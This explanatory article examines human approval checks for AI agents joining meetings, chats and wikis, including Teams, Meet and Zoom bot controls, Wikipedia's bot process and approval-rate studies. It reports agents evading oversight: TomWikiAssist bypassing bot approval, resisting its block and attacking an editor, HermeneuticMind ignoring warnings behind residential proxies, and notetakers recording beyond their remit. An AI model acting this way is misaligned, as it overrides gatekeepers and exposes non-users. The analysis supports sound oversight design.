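# Human approval of AI agents entering shared spaces, and how it fails

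## What an admission check is and what it is meant to do

An admission check is a step where a person decides whether an AI agent may enter a space that several people use, either case by case or by setting a rule in advance. The clearest examples come from video meetings, where note-taking software now often joins as a separate participant.

Calendly, a scheduling software company, offers one such agent, called Notetaker. Calendly's *What to expect when Notetaker joins your meetings* describes what happens when a Notetaker user attends someone else's Zoom meeting. Notetaker connects at the scheduled start time. If the host has set up a waiting room, Notetaker stays there until the host clicks "Admit". A separate message then requests permission to record and names the Notetaker user, and the host chooses "Approve" or "Decline". Notetaker waits up to 15 minutes for the host to arrive and,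 once the host is in the call, about 90 seconds for an answer. It leaves without recording unless the host approves. After approval, everybody else sees a notice that recording is under way and can click "Got it" or leave the meeting. An attendee who wants Notetaker removed has to ask the host.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software, such as joining a call, posting or editing, with some independence from its user. According to San José State University's *Third-party AI "Assistants" in Zoom*, some note-taking services monitor the calendar of anyone who once signed up and join whatever meetings appear there, so the user may never have thought about a particular meeting the agent joins.

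The meeting is a shared space, a place used by several people with different interests. Group chats, wikis and code repositories are shared spaces too. The gatekeeper is the person who decides whether the agent comes in, such as a meeting host, moderator or administrator. In the Calendly case, the agent works for one person, a different person lets it in, and it records everyone else. When the host is also the Notetaker user, they are only confirming their own tool.

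### Three forms of check

A lobby holds each arriving participant until a gatekeeper admits or refuses it. Zoom's waiting room is a lobby, and *How to Effectively Manage AI Meeting Assistants*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, recommends it to hosts as a way to turn away AI bots. In Google Meet's version, guests "knock" to request entry. In March 2026, Google split these requests, from people as well as software, into two queues (Google, 2026). One queue holds the requests that probably need a closer look, and its default action is to deny entry.

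An allowlist is a list of agents, or kinds of request, that the gatekeeper has approved in advance, so they pass without a fresh decision. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, uses the older name, *whitelist*, and describes a list of entities "known to be benign" and approved for use. Allowlists can be very informal. For example, Calendly's recording request includes a box that applies the host's answer to all future requests in the same meeting. A host who ticks it while approving a request also approves any notetakers that arrive later in that meeting.

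A confirmation prompt is a dialog in which a person allows or refuses one request when the agent makes it. Examples include the "Approve" or "Decline" message and the dialog a programmer uses to let a coding agent run a command. As the Notetaker example shows, a single arrival can involve all three forms within a couple of minutes.

### Admitting an agent and approving its actions

Admission lets an agent into a space, while action approval lets an agent already at work do one particular thing. People can be content with what an agent does and still not want it in some settings. *Jarvis* (2026) reports on a proactive speech agent, which speaks up in group conversations without being asked. Of the 23 participants who rated the agent, 14 thought it intervened about the right amount. Yet when people were asked where they would not want it, they most often named formal or high-stakes settings,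 such as interviews and large meetings (nine mentions).

Much of the available evidence is about action approval, mostly by programmers supervising coding agents. It is relevant to admission because in both cases a short request interrupts somebody who is busy with something else. The person has to guess from a few words what the software will do, and saying yes is usually the quickest way back to work.

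Several failings could therefore carry over. Habituation is a weakening response to something a person has seen repeatedly. Alert fatigue is paying less attention to alerts because there are too many, most of them unimportant. Rubber-stamping is approving as a formality, without considering whether to refuse. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, found one who clicked through repeated prompts without looking closely and another who sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on action approval in which paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts.

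The comparison has weak points, and they do not all push in the same direction.

Admission decisions are much rarer than permission prompts in coding tools. Anthropic describes coding prompts that require "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that some users switch approval off because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. A meeting host may see one or two notetakers in an afternoon. Habituation needs repetition, so results from coding tools may exaggerate how inattentive an occasional host will be. They probably apply better to the moderator of a busy public forum. The kind of decision may matter too. In Anthropic's usage data, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. This is suggestive at best, since someone may reject a plan because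 they wanted the work done differently.

But the gatekeeper often knows less. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* were more willing to grant permission when the action matched what they had asked the agent to do. A host looking at a stranger's notetaker never gave it a task, so the host has nothing to compare the request with.

A single admission also covers many later actions, so its consequences are normally more open-ended than those of approving a single command. An admitted agent's scope is what it may see and do, and for how long, and the request may describe only part of it. The Notetaker prompt mentions recording, for example, but Calendly also creates a contact entry for every attendee when the agent joins from a Google or Outlook calendar. *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, describes a more serious case. In February 2025 an engineering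 company dismissed one of its scientists during a remote meeting. The note-taking agent Fireflies.ai kept transcribing after the scientist had left the call, then sent the scientist the transcript, which included a colleague's hope that the replacement would be a "relatively strapping young man". The scientist sued for discrimination in August 2026.

A host who admits a notetaker decides for everyone in the call, whereas a programmer who approves a bad command mostly endangers their own work or their employer's. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that serve one user but come to involve other people. It uses the term "non-user" for someone who is affected by the assistant but does not operate it, such as a person whose speech it picks up. Asking the host does little for non-users. Michigan Public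 (2025) reported that the note-taking service Otter typically asks the host for permission to record and does not, by default, ask the other participants.

Even when every member is asked, their approval may not cover what the agent does with their posts. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes a personal agent that Borges put into nine group chats with friends, sometimes asking each member by name and sometimes just introducing the agent. One mother who had agreed to its presence later posted a photo of her baby. Nobody had explained to her that the agent processed every image and could keep what it derived in a memory belonging to one member of the group. Borges and Gill conclude that consent to an agent's presence differs from consent to its processing of what people post. This is one builder's account of trying out an agent on friends, and Borges has since made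 the agent a commercial product. The account shows that this gap in consent exists, but not how common it is.

In *Require explicit consent for Take Notes with Gemini, recordings, and transcripts* (2026), Google announced a setting that requires meeting participants to actively agree before automatic notes begin. Google paused the rollout in June 2026 to improve the feature.

### What a check can be for

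An admission check can serve at least three purposes besides keeping agents out. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article about human involvement in automated decisions in general, lists nine roles that a human might play. These include correcting errors, slowing a process down, protecting the dignity of the people a decision affects, and giving the law someone to hold liable. The article argues that policymakers rarely state which role they have in mind, and that without such a statement nobody can tell whether the human is helping. Admission checks likewise need a stated purpose before anyone can tell whether they are helping.

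One purpose of an admission check is to give notice. A name in the lobby or a recording message lets people know that an agent is present, so they can object, speak more carefully or leave. This works even if the host admits every agent, as long as the notice reaches the other participants. Calendly warns that some administrator settings block chat messages from non-human participants, in which case attendees may never see its consent message.

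A check also assigns responsibility, because it identifies the person who let the agent in. Whether that is fair depends on what the person could have known. Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, in which ten sailors died. The display showing which station had steering control was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong one was steering. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, and nobody who had developed or deployed the system faced any known consequences. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and warns against using the human as a scapegoat. A host who had 90 seconds and one line of text is poorly placed to answer for what a vendor later does with a transcript.

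Finally, a check can create a record of which agents entered, when, and who approved them. Microsoft's *Manage external bots and their access to meetings hosted in your organization* advises administrators to watch audit logs for unusual participant activity. A log may be the only way to find out later what an agent was present for, though it doesn't keep any agent out.

### The chain, and how much it stops

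For a check to keep an agent out, or to limit what it does inside, several things have to go right in order:

1. The platform, or a person, recognises the newcomer as an agent.
2. A request reaches a gatekeeper, or a rule that a gatekeeper set earlier.
3. The gatekeeper or the rule admits or refuses the agent.
4. Admission gives the agent a scope.
5. Someone can remove the agent if it turns out to be unwelcome.

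Two quantities summarise the part of the chain that ends with the decision. Coverage is the share of unwanted agents that meet the check at all. The catch rate is the share of unwanted agents reaching the check that the gatekeeper refuses. Multiplying them gives the share that the check stops:

**share of unwanted agents stopped = coverage × catch rate**

In an invented example, 100 unwanted agents try to enter meetings, coverage is 80% and the catch rate is 50%. Eighty agents meet the check and gatekeepers refuse 40 of them, so the check stops 40% of the unwanted agents. Of the 60 that get in, gatekeepers approved 40, and the other 20 never met a gatekeeper. The other rows below, also invented, show what happens when the gatekeeper never makes a mistake.

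| Coverage | Catch rate | Unwanted agents stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 100% | 80% |
| 30% | 100% | 30% |

Coverage limits the share of unwanted agents that a check can stop. A perfect gatekeeper who sees only 30% of them stops fewer than a mediocre one who sees 80%. The formula also shows which improvement would stop more agents. Starting from the first row, raising the catch rate by ten points stops eight more agents in every hundred, while raising coverage by ten points stops five more. If coverage were 30% and the catch rate 90%, ten more points of catch rate would stop three more agents, and ten more points of coverage would stop nine more. This assumes that the catch rate stays the same as coverage grows. It may not, because the agents that previously bypassed the check could also be the hardest to judge.

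"Unwanted" must be defined by a standard that does not depend on the gatekeeper's answer, such as the organisation's policy or what the people present would have chosen had they understood the request. Otherwise every decision is correct by definition. A gatekeeper who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100%, so judging a gatekeeper also requires the false refusal rate, which is the share of acceptable agents or requests that the gatekeeper refuses. Published figures often give neither rate and instead report an approval rate, which is the share of all requests, good and bad, that people approve.

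Low coverage is already a practical problem. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), another law firm's briefing, covers a class action against Granola, whose note-taking tool works from the audio on its user's own computer. No bot joins the call, so even a careful host has nothing to refuse, and the optional notices to other participants are off by default. Calendly also now offers a way to record Zoom meetings without a visible participant. Some agents that do join visibly still escape the check. Teams holds detected bots in the lobby, but Microsoft acknowledges that it fails to detect some of them.

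## How an arriving agent is recognised

A gatekeeper can treat a newcomer as an agent only if a person or software has identified it as one. Meeting platforms increasingly try to identify agents themselves by examining how each participant connects. Other shared spaces require the person who runs an agent to announce it and ask for permission first. Wikipedia has long done this for automated editing.

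### Detection in Microsoft Teams

Until 2026, Microsoft Teams showed an outside notetaker as a normal participant, according to Topedia's *Meeting Bot Detection in Microsoft Teams* (2026). In March 2026 Microsoft announced a detection system in *Identify external bots joining your Teams meetings* (2026). It looks for "external" bots, which are agents from outside the organisation that hosts the meeting. The process runs as follows:

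1. Teams collects signals while a participant is joining. Microsoft describes them only as "infrastructural and behavioral", which presumably covers where the connection comes from and how the participant acts.
2. If the signals suggest a bot, Teams labels the participant. The lobby then lists it under "Suspected threats", apart from the people under "Waiting".
3. Teams holds the labelled participant in the lobby, even if the meeting's settings would let other people walk straight in.
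4. Someone with the right to admit participants has to admit the bot explicitly. As SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Adds New Teams Controls to Block Unauthorized AI Bots From Meetings* reports, there is no one-click "Admit" option for bots, and "Admit all" produces a warning if the group includes one.
5. A confirmation message reminds that person of the risk of letting a bot in.
6. An admitted bot stays marked as unverified, and the organiser can remove it during the call.

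The system replaces a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software, which Microsoft is retiring.

The forced lobby matters most in meetings whose organiser lets people bypass the lobby, because notetakers could previously enter those meetings without anyone deciding to admit them. The extra click and the reminder are meant to stop hosts from admitting bots by accident. Microsoft's roadmap entry, *Identify bots joining your Teams meetings* (2026), gives the aim as ensuring that "no one inadvertently accepts" external bots. These measures don't help much when a host reads the warning and still can't tell whether the notetaker should be there. The label only shows that the newcomer is probably a bot, and a client's agreed notetaker would carry the same label as a stranger's.

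Depending on the meeting's settings, presenters as well as organisers can admit participants from the lobby. A presenter who brought a notetaker could therefore let it in without the organiser ever considering the request. For this reason, Microsoft recommends changing the setting so that only organisers and co-organisers can admit participants.

Microsoft acknowledges that Teams misses some bots and sometimes labels a person as a bot. An organiser can correct a wrong label by admitting the person and selecting "This is not a bot", which changes the label for that meeting. Microsoft asks users to report missed bots, but users can only report bots they notice, so those that pass most convincingly for people are the least likely to be reported.

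An undetected bot may still face the admission check. If the organiser holds every outside participant in the lobby, the bot waits there under whatever name it has, and an attentive organiser may refuse it. In such meetings, the detection failure lowers the catch rate. If the lobby is open, the failure lowers coverage because the bot enters without being checked.

Microsoft claims "high accuracy levels" in its guidance but gives no figure. Even a small error rate could matter, because people usually outnumber bots. Suppose that 1,000 outside participants join an organisation's meetings in a week and 20 of them are bots. If Teams detects 90% of the bots and mislabels 1% of the people, the "Suspected threats" lists will contain 18 bots and about 10 people, so more than a third of the labels will be wrong. These numbers are invented, but organisers might reasonably distrust a label that was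 wrong this often. Microsoft could reduce such mistakes by labelling only the clearest cases, but Teams would then miss more bots.

An organisation could measure how well Teams detects bots by sending test bots into its own meetings and counting how many of them Teams labels. The result would apply only to the kinds of bot it thought to test.

### Taking the decision away from the host

Administrators control detection through a meeting policy, which they can apply to the whole organisation or to particular users and groups. AdminDroid, a software vendor, lists three settings:

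| Setting | Name in Microsoft's command-line tool | What happens to an external bot | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not detect bots | AllowAllBots | It joins like any other outside participant | Whoever runs the ordinary lobby, if there is one |
| When detected, require approval before joining (the default) | RequireApprovalWhenDetected | It waits in the lobby with a label | The organiser or, in some meetings, a presenter |
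| Block detected bots | BlockDetectedBots | It cannot join | The administrator, in advance |

Microsoft's guidance page has used the name AllowBots for the setting that turns detection off, while *Notetaking Bots Controlled by New Teams Meeting Policy* (Redmond, 2026) uses AllowAllBots in its commands for administrators.

The release dates for bot detection and blocking in Teams have changed repeatedly. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Teams Meetings to Block Third-Party Recording Bots* (2026), Microsoft first planned to finish releasing detection by mid-June 2026. After several postponements, it gave the end of October as the completion date. The blocking option appeared on Microsoft's public roadmap on 22 June, in *Block all identified external bots automatically from joining your meetings* (2026). Early press reports gave August and then September for its release. Microsoft's *Admin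 policy to automatically block identified external meeting bots from joining meetings* (2026), as updated on 3 November, gives the end of November as the completion date for the general release. Blocking is off unless an administrator turns it on.

The blocking option removes the organiser's judgement altogether. Law (2026), in *Microsoft Teams to Block External Bots Automatically as AI Notetaker Crackdown Hardens*, argues that the approval step asked a lot of organisers, who had to notice the bot, weigh the risk and choose correctly in the opening seconds of a call, and a large organisation may hold thousands of calls a day. Microsoft put blocking on the roadmap while the approval step was still reaching customers, and it had already said in March that it intended to offer administrators more detailed controls. These dates don't support the conclusion that Microsoft had watched hosts decide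 badly and given up on them. The option suggests that some organisations would rather not depend on a host's decision, however well hosts make it.

In the formula, blocking raises the catch rate for detected bots to 100% but does not change the detection rate. Suppose Teams detects 70 of every 100 unwanted bots and organisers refuse half of those when asked to approve them. Approval then stops 35 bots and blocking stops 70, but the 30 undetected bots enter in both cases. Law likewise describes the blocking option as only as good as the detection behind it.

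If detection works equally well on bots that an organiser would have admitted, blocking would also turn away 70 of every 100 of them. TechRadar's *Microsoft Teams administrators finally get the option to block external bots* reports that Microsoft leaves the option off by default because of the risk to legitimate assistants. An organiser may know that a client asked beforehand to bring a notetaker, whereas the administrator wrote the rule before anyone had scheduled the meeting. But the administrator is more likely to know which vendors the organisation has vetted and what its data rules require. Assigning the policy by group is a partial compromise. Law suggests that legal, finance, HR and executive teams could use a hard block while everyone else keeps the approval step.

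Blocking could also be worse than approval for people whom Teams mistakes for bots. Under the approval setting, a mislabelled person waits in the lobby until an organiser corrects the label. Law reports that blocked bots never reach the lobby. If Teams treats a mislabelled person in the same way, no organiser would see the mistake, and the person would have to contact somebody outside the meeting. Microsoft's notice about blocking gives no procedure for this.

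Microsoft sells its own AI assistant, Copilot, which produces meeting notes and competes with the products that Teams now labels as suspected threats. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 96% of Microsoft 365's more than 450 million users have no Copilot licence. It notes that cynics will see the detection feature as an attempt to protect Copilot sales, but considers detection justified. Teams' built-in transcription displays a notice to everyone in the meeting and keeps the transcript in the organisation's own storage, while an outside notetaker takes the data elsewhere. However, the policy sorts agents by where they come from and doesn't cover Copilot or agents that the hosting organisation has registered itself, so blocking external bots doesn't help people who object to AI note-taking as such.

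### Google Meet's two queues

In 2023, Google moved Meet's requests to join from a dialog to a side panel, where hosts could take their time. The dialog had covered so much of the screen that, as Google (2023) acknowledged, users could feel pressure to accept or refuse quickly to get rid of it.

The two queues Google Meet introduced in March 2026 go further by sorting the requests to join. Google's announcement does not mention bots, but *Google Meet Launches Update to Better Screen Suspicious Bots* (McCann, 2026) reports that one queue holds automated bots, suspicious connections and people whose identity Google cannot immediately verify. According to McCann, the other holds people who are on the invitation or belong to the host's organisation, and the host can admit them quickly.

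Two notetaker companies tell customers that Google Meet may flag their agents' requests to join. MiiTel's *Google Meet's new feature may cause meeting bots to appear* (2026) warns that its recording bot may now appear in a queue headed "Potential risk". Airspeed's *Google Meet "Potential Risk" FAQ* (2026) says that Meet may flag any outside bot this way.

When an arrival is doubtful, Meet suggests refusing it, while Teams shows a warning and prompts for an explicit decision. Meet also sorts arrivals by risk rather than by whether they are software, so a consultant joining from an unfamiliar connection could land in the same queue as a notetaker. Google gives administrators no control over the feature, so the host can always override the suggested refusal and an organisation cannot use the feature to impose a stricter rule. The feature reaches more people than the Teams policy because Google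 has made it available to personal accounts as well as organisations.

Hosts can override a suggested refusal, and vendors have an obvious interest in persuading them to do so. MiiTel and Airspeed both explain how to admit their bots from the menu beside the bot's name. This is ordinary customer support, and many of those hosts will have invited the bot themselves. But Airspeed also tells hosts that its notetaker is safe to admit and that they can verify this by checking that its name matches what their organisation expects. The name is only what the agent calls itself, so a match does not establish who sent the agent, let alone that the agent is safe.

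### Zoom ties agents to their users

Zoom, by contrast, does not separate suspected bots from people in the waiting room, so hosts have to spot them by name. The University of Michigan's *Third-Party Apps/Bots Join Meetings Without an Invite* explains that bots enter the waiting room "like any other participant".

Watching for bots can be a lot to ask of someone who is also running the meeting. In August 2026, TruthinDC (2026), in *We need a setting to allow admins to prohibits bots from entering*, asked Zoom to develop bot detection and a setting that bans bots from chosen meetings. The user hosts meetings where people share personal information in confidence, much as they would at Alcoholics Anonymous, and complains that hosts must stop bots one at a time and that missing one could expose what people said. Three weeks later, Zoom's community manager called it a great suggestion and pointed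 the user to the feature request form.

Zoom requires many agents to identify the person they work for. Outside developers often build notetakers with Zoom's Meeting SDK, a software kit for connecting other programs to Zoom meetings. Zoom's *Requiring authorization for meetings joined outside of an app's account* announced that these apps could no longer join other accounts' meetings anonymously. Zoom explained that anonymous apps make it hard for administrators to apply their policies and for participants to understand why an app is there. The rule took effect on 2 March 2026, a week later than first planned, according to Zoom's *Updates to Meeting SDK authorization*.

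An app can now join a Zoom meeting either as its user or as the user's assistant, with an "on behalf of" token. Zoom describes the token as a short-lived, single-use credential that links the app to a specific user in the participant list. A reply in the Zoom developer forum thread *Is OAuth + ZAK now required for participant-only Meeting SDK apps* adds that the token depends on that user being in the meeting. This should prevent a notetaker using such a token from attending a meeting that its user has skipped, which is a common complaint about software that joins meetings from a calendar.

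Unlike a bot label, attribution shows the host which colleague a notetaker belongs to, so the host can ask that colleague why it is there. But the link to a user does not show that anyone else in the meeting agreed to the agent, and the host still has to notice the agent and decide whether to allow it.

Organisations that want a firmer rule on Zoom can use broader settings. The University of Michigan recommends that hosts of mostly internal meetings require participants to sign in with a university account, which keeps out outside guests as well as outside bots. Virginia Commonwealth University used to block unwanted Zoom apps one at a time, but their number grew so quickly that in March 2026 it switched to allowing only approved apps. The approved list includes no outside note-taking apps. Zoom's *Administrative settings for automated meeting tools* points administrators to a report of the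 apps that accessed meeting content during the previous 30 days.

Microsoft is also adding a way for vendors to declare their bots in Teams, by registering them and including an identifying marker in each request to join. SecurityWeek reports that registered bots will appear under "Waiting", alongside verified people, while unregistered ones remain among the suspected threats. This gives vendors a reason to be open about what their software is, but a registered notetaker that nobody invited would avoid being listed as a suspected threat. The host would still have to judge whether the bot belongs in the meeting, because registration identifies only the company that made it. Platforms also need a way to check that a marker is genuine, which is the purpose of signed agent identities.

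### Declaring a bot on Wikipedia

English Wikipedia has a much more demanding form of declaration. Its bot policy predates today's AI agents by many years and requires approval before most automated editing begins:

1. The operator, who is the person running the bot, creates a separate account for it. The account's page identifies it as a bot and names the operator's own account.
2. The operator files a public request that describes the task, how often the bot will edit and how closely a person will supervise it.
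3. Other editors comment and raise objections. Members of the Bot Approvals Group, a group of experienced volunteers, consider whether the task is useful, technically sound and supported by the community.
4. If the proposal looks reasonable, a member of the group authorises a trial, usually limited to a certain number of edits or days. The operator reports the results.
5. A member of the group approves or declines the request. After approval, the account normally receives a "bot" flag, which lets editors filter its work out of the list of recent changes.

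Approval covers the task in the request, so an operator who wants the bot to do something substantially different has to ask again. Administrators can block a bot that malfunctions or runs without approval.

A meeting host sees a name and perhaps a warning. Wikipedia volunteers reviewing a bot see its stated purpose, an accountable operator and a sample of its work, and they can take days or weeks to decide, so they should probably make better decisions. But they only review bots whose operators apply. Anyone can open an ordinary Wikipedia account, and an agent that uses one looks like a new human editor until its behaviour suggests otherwise. A careful approval process can therefore have a high catch rate among the agents it reviews but low coverage of the agents that enter.

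In March 2026 an AI agent using the account name TomWikiAssist bypassed the approval process. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* dates its first edits to the first week of that month. The agent worked on topics related to AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several new articles. One of them, about the forecasting project Long Bets, was a competent summary that could have passed a casual review. Volunteer patrollers, who look at every new article, recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March, within days of the agent's first edits.

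The agent disclosed only then that it was built with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a model act autonomously. It also added a notice to its user page saying that an AI agent operated the account. An editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger safety features in Claude, and the agent stopped replying. Another editor formally blocked the account.

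After the block, the agent could still edit its own discussion page, as blocked accounts usually can. Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked it asked there what it had been for. The agent answered at length and named a person as its operator. Another editor tried the character string again, without effect. The agent then wrote a complaint about that editor's conduct and asked uninvolved editors to consider filing it formally. It lost access to the discussion page as a result. The editor it had complained about later found evidence in public code records that the operator had changed the agent's software between the two attempts to stop it.

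Wikipedia's patrollers caught the AI agent TomWikiAssist after it had started editing, when they noticed the prose in its new articles. An agent that only made small changes to existing articles would not have gone through the review of new articles. TomWikiAssist's editing speed would not necessarily have revealed it either. Some editors argued that Wikipedia's existing rule against "bot-like editing" already applied, but others pointed out that an AI agent can work at a human pace and volume, as The Wikipedian reports TomWikiAssist did.

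TomWikiAssist's confession was useful, but Wikipedia could not count on getting one. The agent had also volunteered a name that nobody could easily confirm, on a site that strictly limits what editors may reveal about each other's real identities. In the bot approval process, an operator comes forward and accepts responsibility, but here editors had only the agent's word for who was responsible.

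A less cooperative case followed within two weeks. On 19 March, editors reported a suspected agent called HermeneuticMind, which was making AI-generated edits to a range of articles. It ignored warnings and connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. Editors blocked it too.

Both accounts left obvious traces, and The Wikipedian judges that neither was hard to catch. These two cases are weak evidence of how often Wikipedia recognises agents, because an agent that writes well enough, edits quietly and never admits what it is will not appear in any list of known cases. The same problem affects Microsoft's reports of missed bots and every other count based on agents somebody has noticed. In one Wikipedia discussion, an editor bet that anyone taking part could create an agent to edit the site undetected, an opinion that counts of blocked accounts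 cannot refute.

### Agents that no entrance sees

Some agents get in because the platform correctly recognises an account but does not check who or what is using it. Recall, a company that supplies meeting bots to developers, explains in its help page *Google Meet* that a bot signed in to an account on the invitation goes directly into the meeting. The platform treats the bot as an invited participant, so the host receives no request to admit it.

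In August 2026, a commenter in the Zoom community thread *How do I disable AI Notetakers* wrote that requiring participants to sign in had helped, but that some notetakers still joined through a participant's own account. This is one user's observation and does not show how common the practice is. A sign-in check can keep out software that has no valid account, but an agent can pass it by using an account that a member has lent it.

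Software that records on a participant's own device is even harder to recognise, because it may not add a participant for the platform to examine. Granola's tool works this way, so even a perfectly accurate check on joining participants would not detect it. Recall also sells a desktop recording product, which its help page suggests to developers whose customers object to a visible bot in the participant grid.

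That suggestion concerns how the bot looks on screen, but it also points to a possible side effect of stricter admission checks. A visible notetaker now has to get past warnings, labels that mark it as suspicious and recommendations to refuse it, while a recorder on a laptop faces none of these. If enough users switch to laptop recorders, a platform could get better at detecting bots and still detect a smaller share of all recording. There are no figures here on whether users are switching, but a fall in the number of bots in an organisation's lobbies would not prove that fewer agents are listening.

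Zoom's Realtime Media Streams deliver meeting content directly to an app, without the app joining as a participant. Zoom recommends the streams to developers who need continuous data access or persistent recording. Its guidance on managing automated tools distinguishes these apps from tools that join as participants and therefore show up in features such as the waiting room. Zoom can manage these apps' access and report on it to administrators, but a host watching the waiting room would not see them arrive. Approval therefore has to happen elsewhere, usually in an account setting that most people in the meeting will never see.

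A host may have no setting for keeping out a recorder that runs on somebody's laptop. To keep one out, the host has to ask the people in the call whether they are running one and rely on their answers.

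## What approval rates do and do not show

When a request reaches a person, their answer is the easiest thing to record. The best-known approval rates come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Both figures describe programmers approving an agent's actions, so they don't measure how often hosts admit agents.

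Anthropic grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that a 97% approval rate suggests many users are clicking reflexively. That rate does not establish this, because people who read every prompt carefully would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were harmless.

### The arithmetic of an approval rate

An approval rate depends on three quantities. Let p be the share of requests that are bad, h the catch rate and f the false refusal rate. People refuse a share p·h of all requests because they catch something bad, and a further share (1 − p)·f by mistake. They approve the rest:

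**approval rate = 1 − [p·h + (1 − p)·f]**

Suppose one request in a thousand is bad, so p is 0.1%. Inattentive users catch 13.6% of the bad requests and refuse 3% of the acceptable ones. Alert users catch every bad request and refuse 2.9% of the acceptable ones. The table shows what happens to 100,000 requests in each group.

| | Inattentive users | Alert users |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests refused, out of 100 | about 14 | 100 |
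| Acceptable requests refused, out of 99,900 | 2,997 | 2,897 |
| Requests approved | 96,989 | 97,003 |
| Approval rate | 97.0% | 97.0% |

The inattentive users approved 86 bad requests and the alert users approved none, yet the alert users have a slightly higher approval rate. When bad requests are this rare, catching all of them instead of none changes the approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. A small change in how often people refuse acceptable requests would hide that difference.

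An approval rate is more informative when bad requests are common. If 10% of requests are bad, people who refuse 3% of all requests catch at most 30% of the bad ones. Calculating this limit requires an estimate of the share of requests that are bad, which approval counts do not provide.

Comparisons over time have the same weakness. Anthropic's earlier engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%. Since then, users may have become less careful, Claude may have made fewer requests that anyone would want to refuse, or the mix of users may have changed. Neither figure covers sessions where users had turned the prompts off.

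Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which shows that they are willing to refuse. It doesn't show that they neglect permission prompts, since a user can reject a safe plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that tools distinguish between refusing a single action and refusing a whole approach. It also warns designers against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, since they may come from fatigue.

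### Planting requests that are known to be bad

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which requests are bad before people answer them. Anthropic did this in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers recruited through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

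Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% among testers who had answered 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also tested auto mode, an automatic check that can replace the prompts, on the same commands. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

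| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and auto mode reviewed the same commands, so auto mode's advantage cannot come from easier examples. The testers caught very little that auto mode missed, and 110 commands got past both.

Auto mode's 89% is also hard to interpret without a false refusal rate, which Anthropic's August article does not give for this experiment. The earlier Anthropic post reports that the version then in use blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions, so it was not simply refusing everything. That version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, which is somewhat worse than the 11% auto mode missed in the experiment.

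With 1,053 testers, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. The larger doubt is whether the results apply to real work. Testers used a disposable environment, so they might reasonably have assumed that a destructive command would destroy nothing of value. They might look harder at a command aimed at their employer's database. But in other ways the experiment probably made testers look more careful than ordinary users. They knew that someone was evaluating them, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas a harmful request in real work can look routine.

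Anthropic also published the result in the article that announced auto mode as the default, so it had a product to justify. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), commenting on that article, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resistance to planted instructions. A chart caption that Willison reproduces calls the participants "paid developers", while the article's text calls them professional testers. The difference matters because recognising a dangerous command takes some expertise.

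Anthropic's argument is against how people typically approve actions, not against the most careful review they can do. In its earlier post, Anthropic concedes that someone who carefully reviews every action would arguably lose some protection by switching to auto mode.

Some evidence from real work fits the experiment. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures leave out harmful actions that users refused to approve, so they are not catch rates. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

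*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a very different catch rate. In one group of its experiment, 34 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping, and approved or refused each of its 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. The group refused those seven 59.6% of the time and approved the eleven actions that the task required 94.1% of the time.

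In the simulation, where 39% of requests were bad, these people approved about 73% of all requests, which sounds much more discerning than 97%. But if only one in a thousand requests had been bad, and they had refused good and bad requests each at the same rate as in the simulation, they would have approved 94%. Somebody who saw only that number might well have concluded that they were rubber-stamping.

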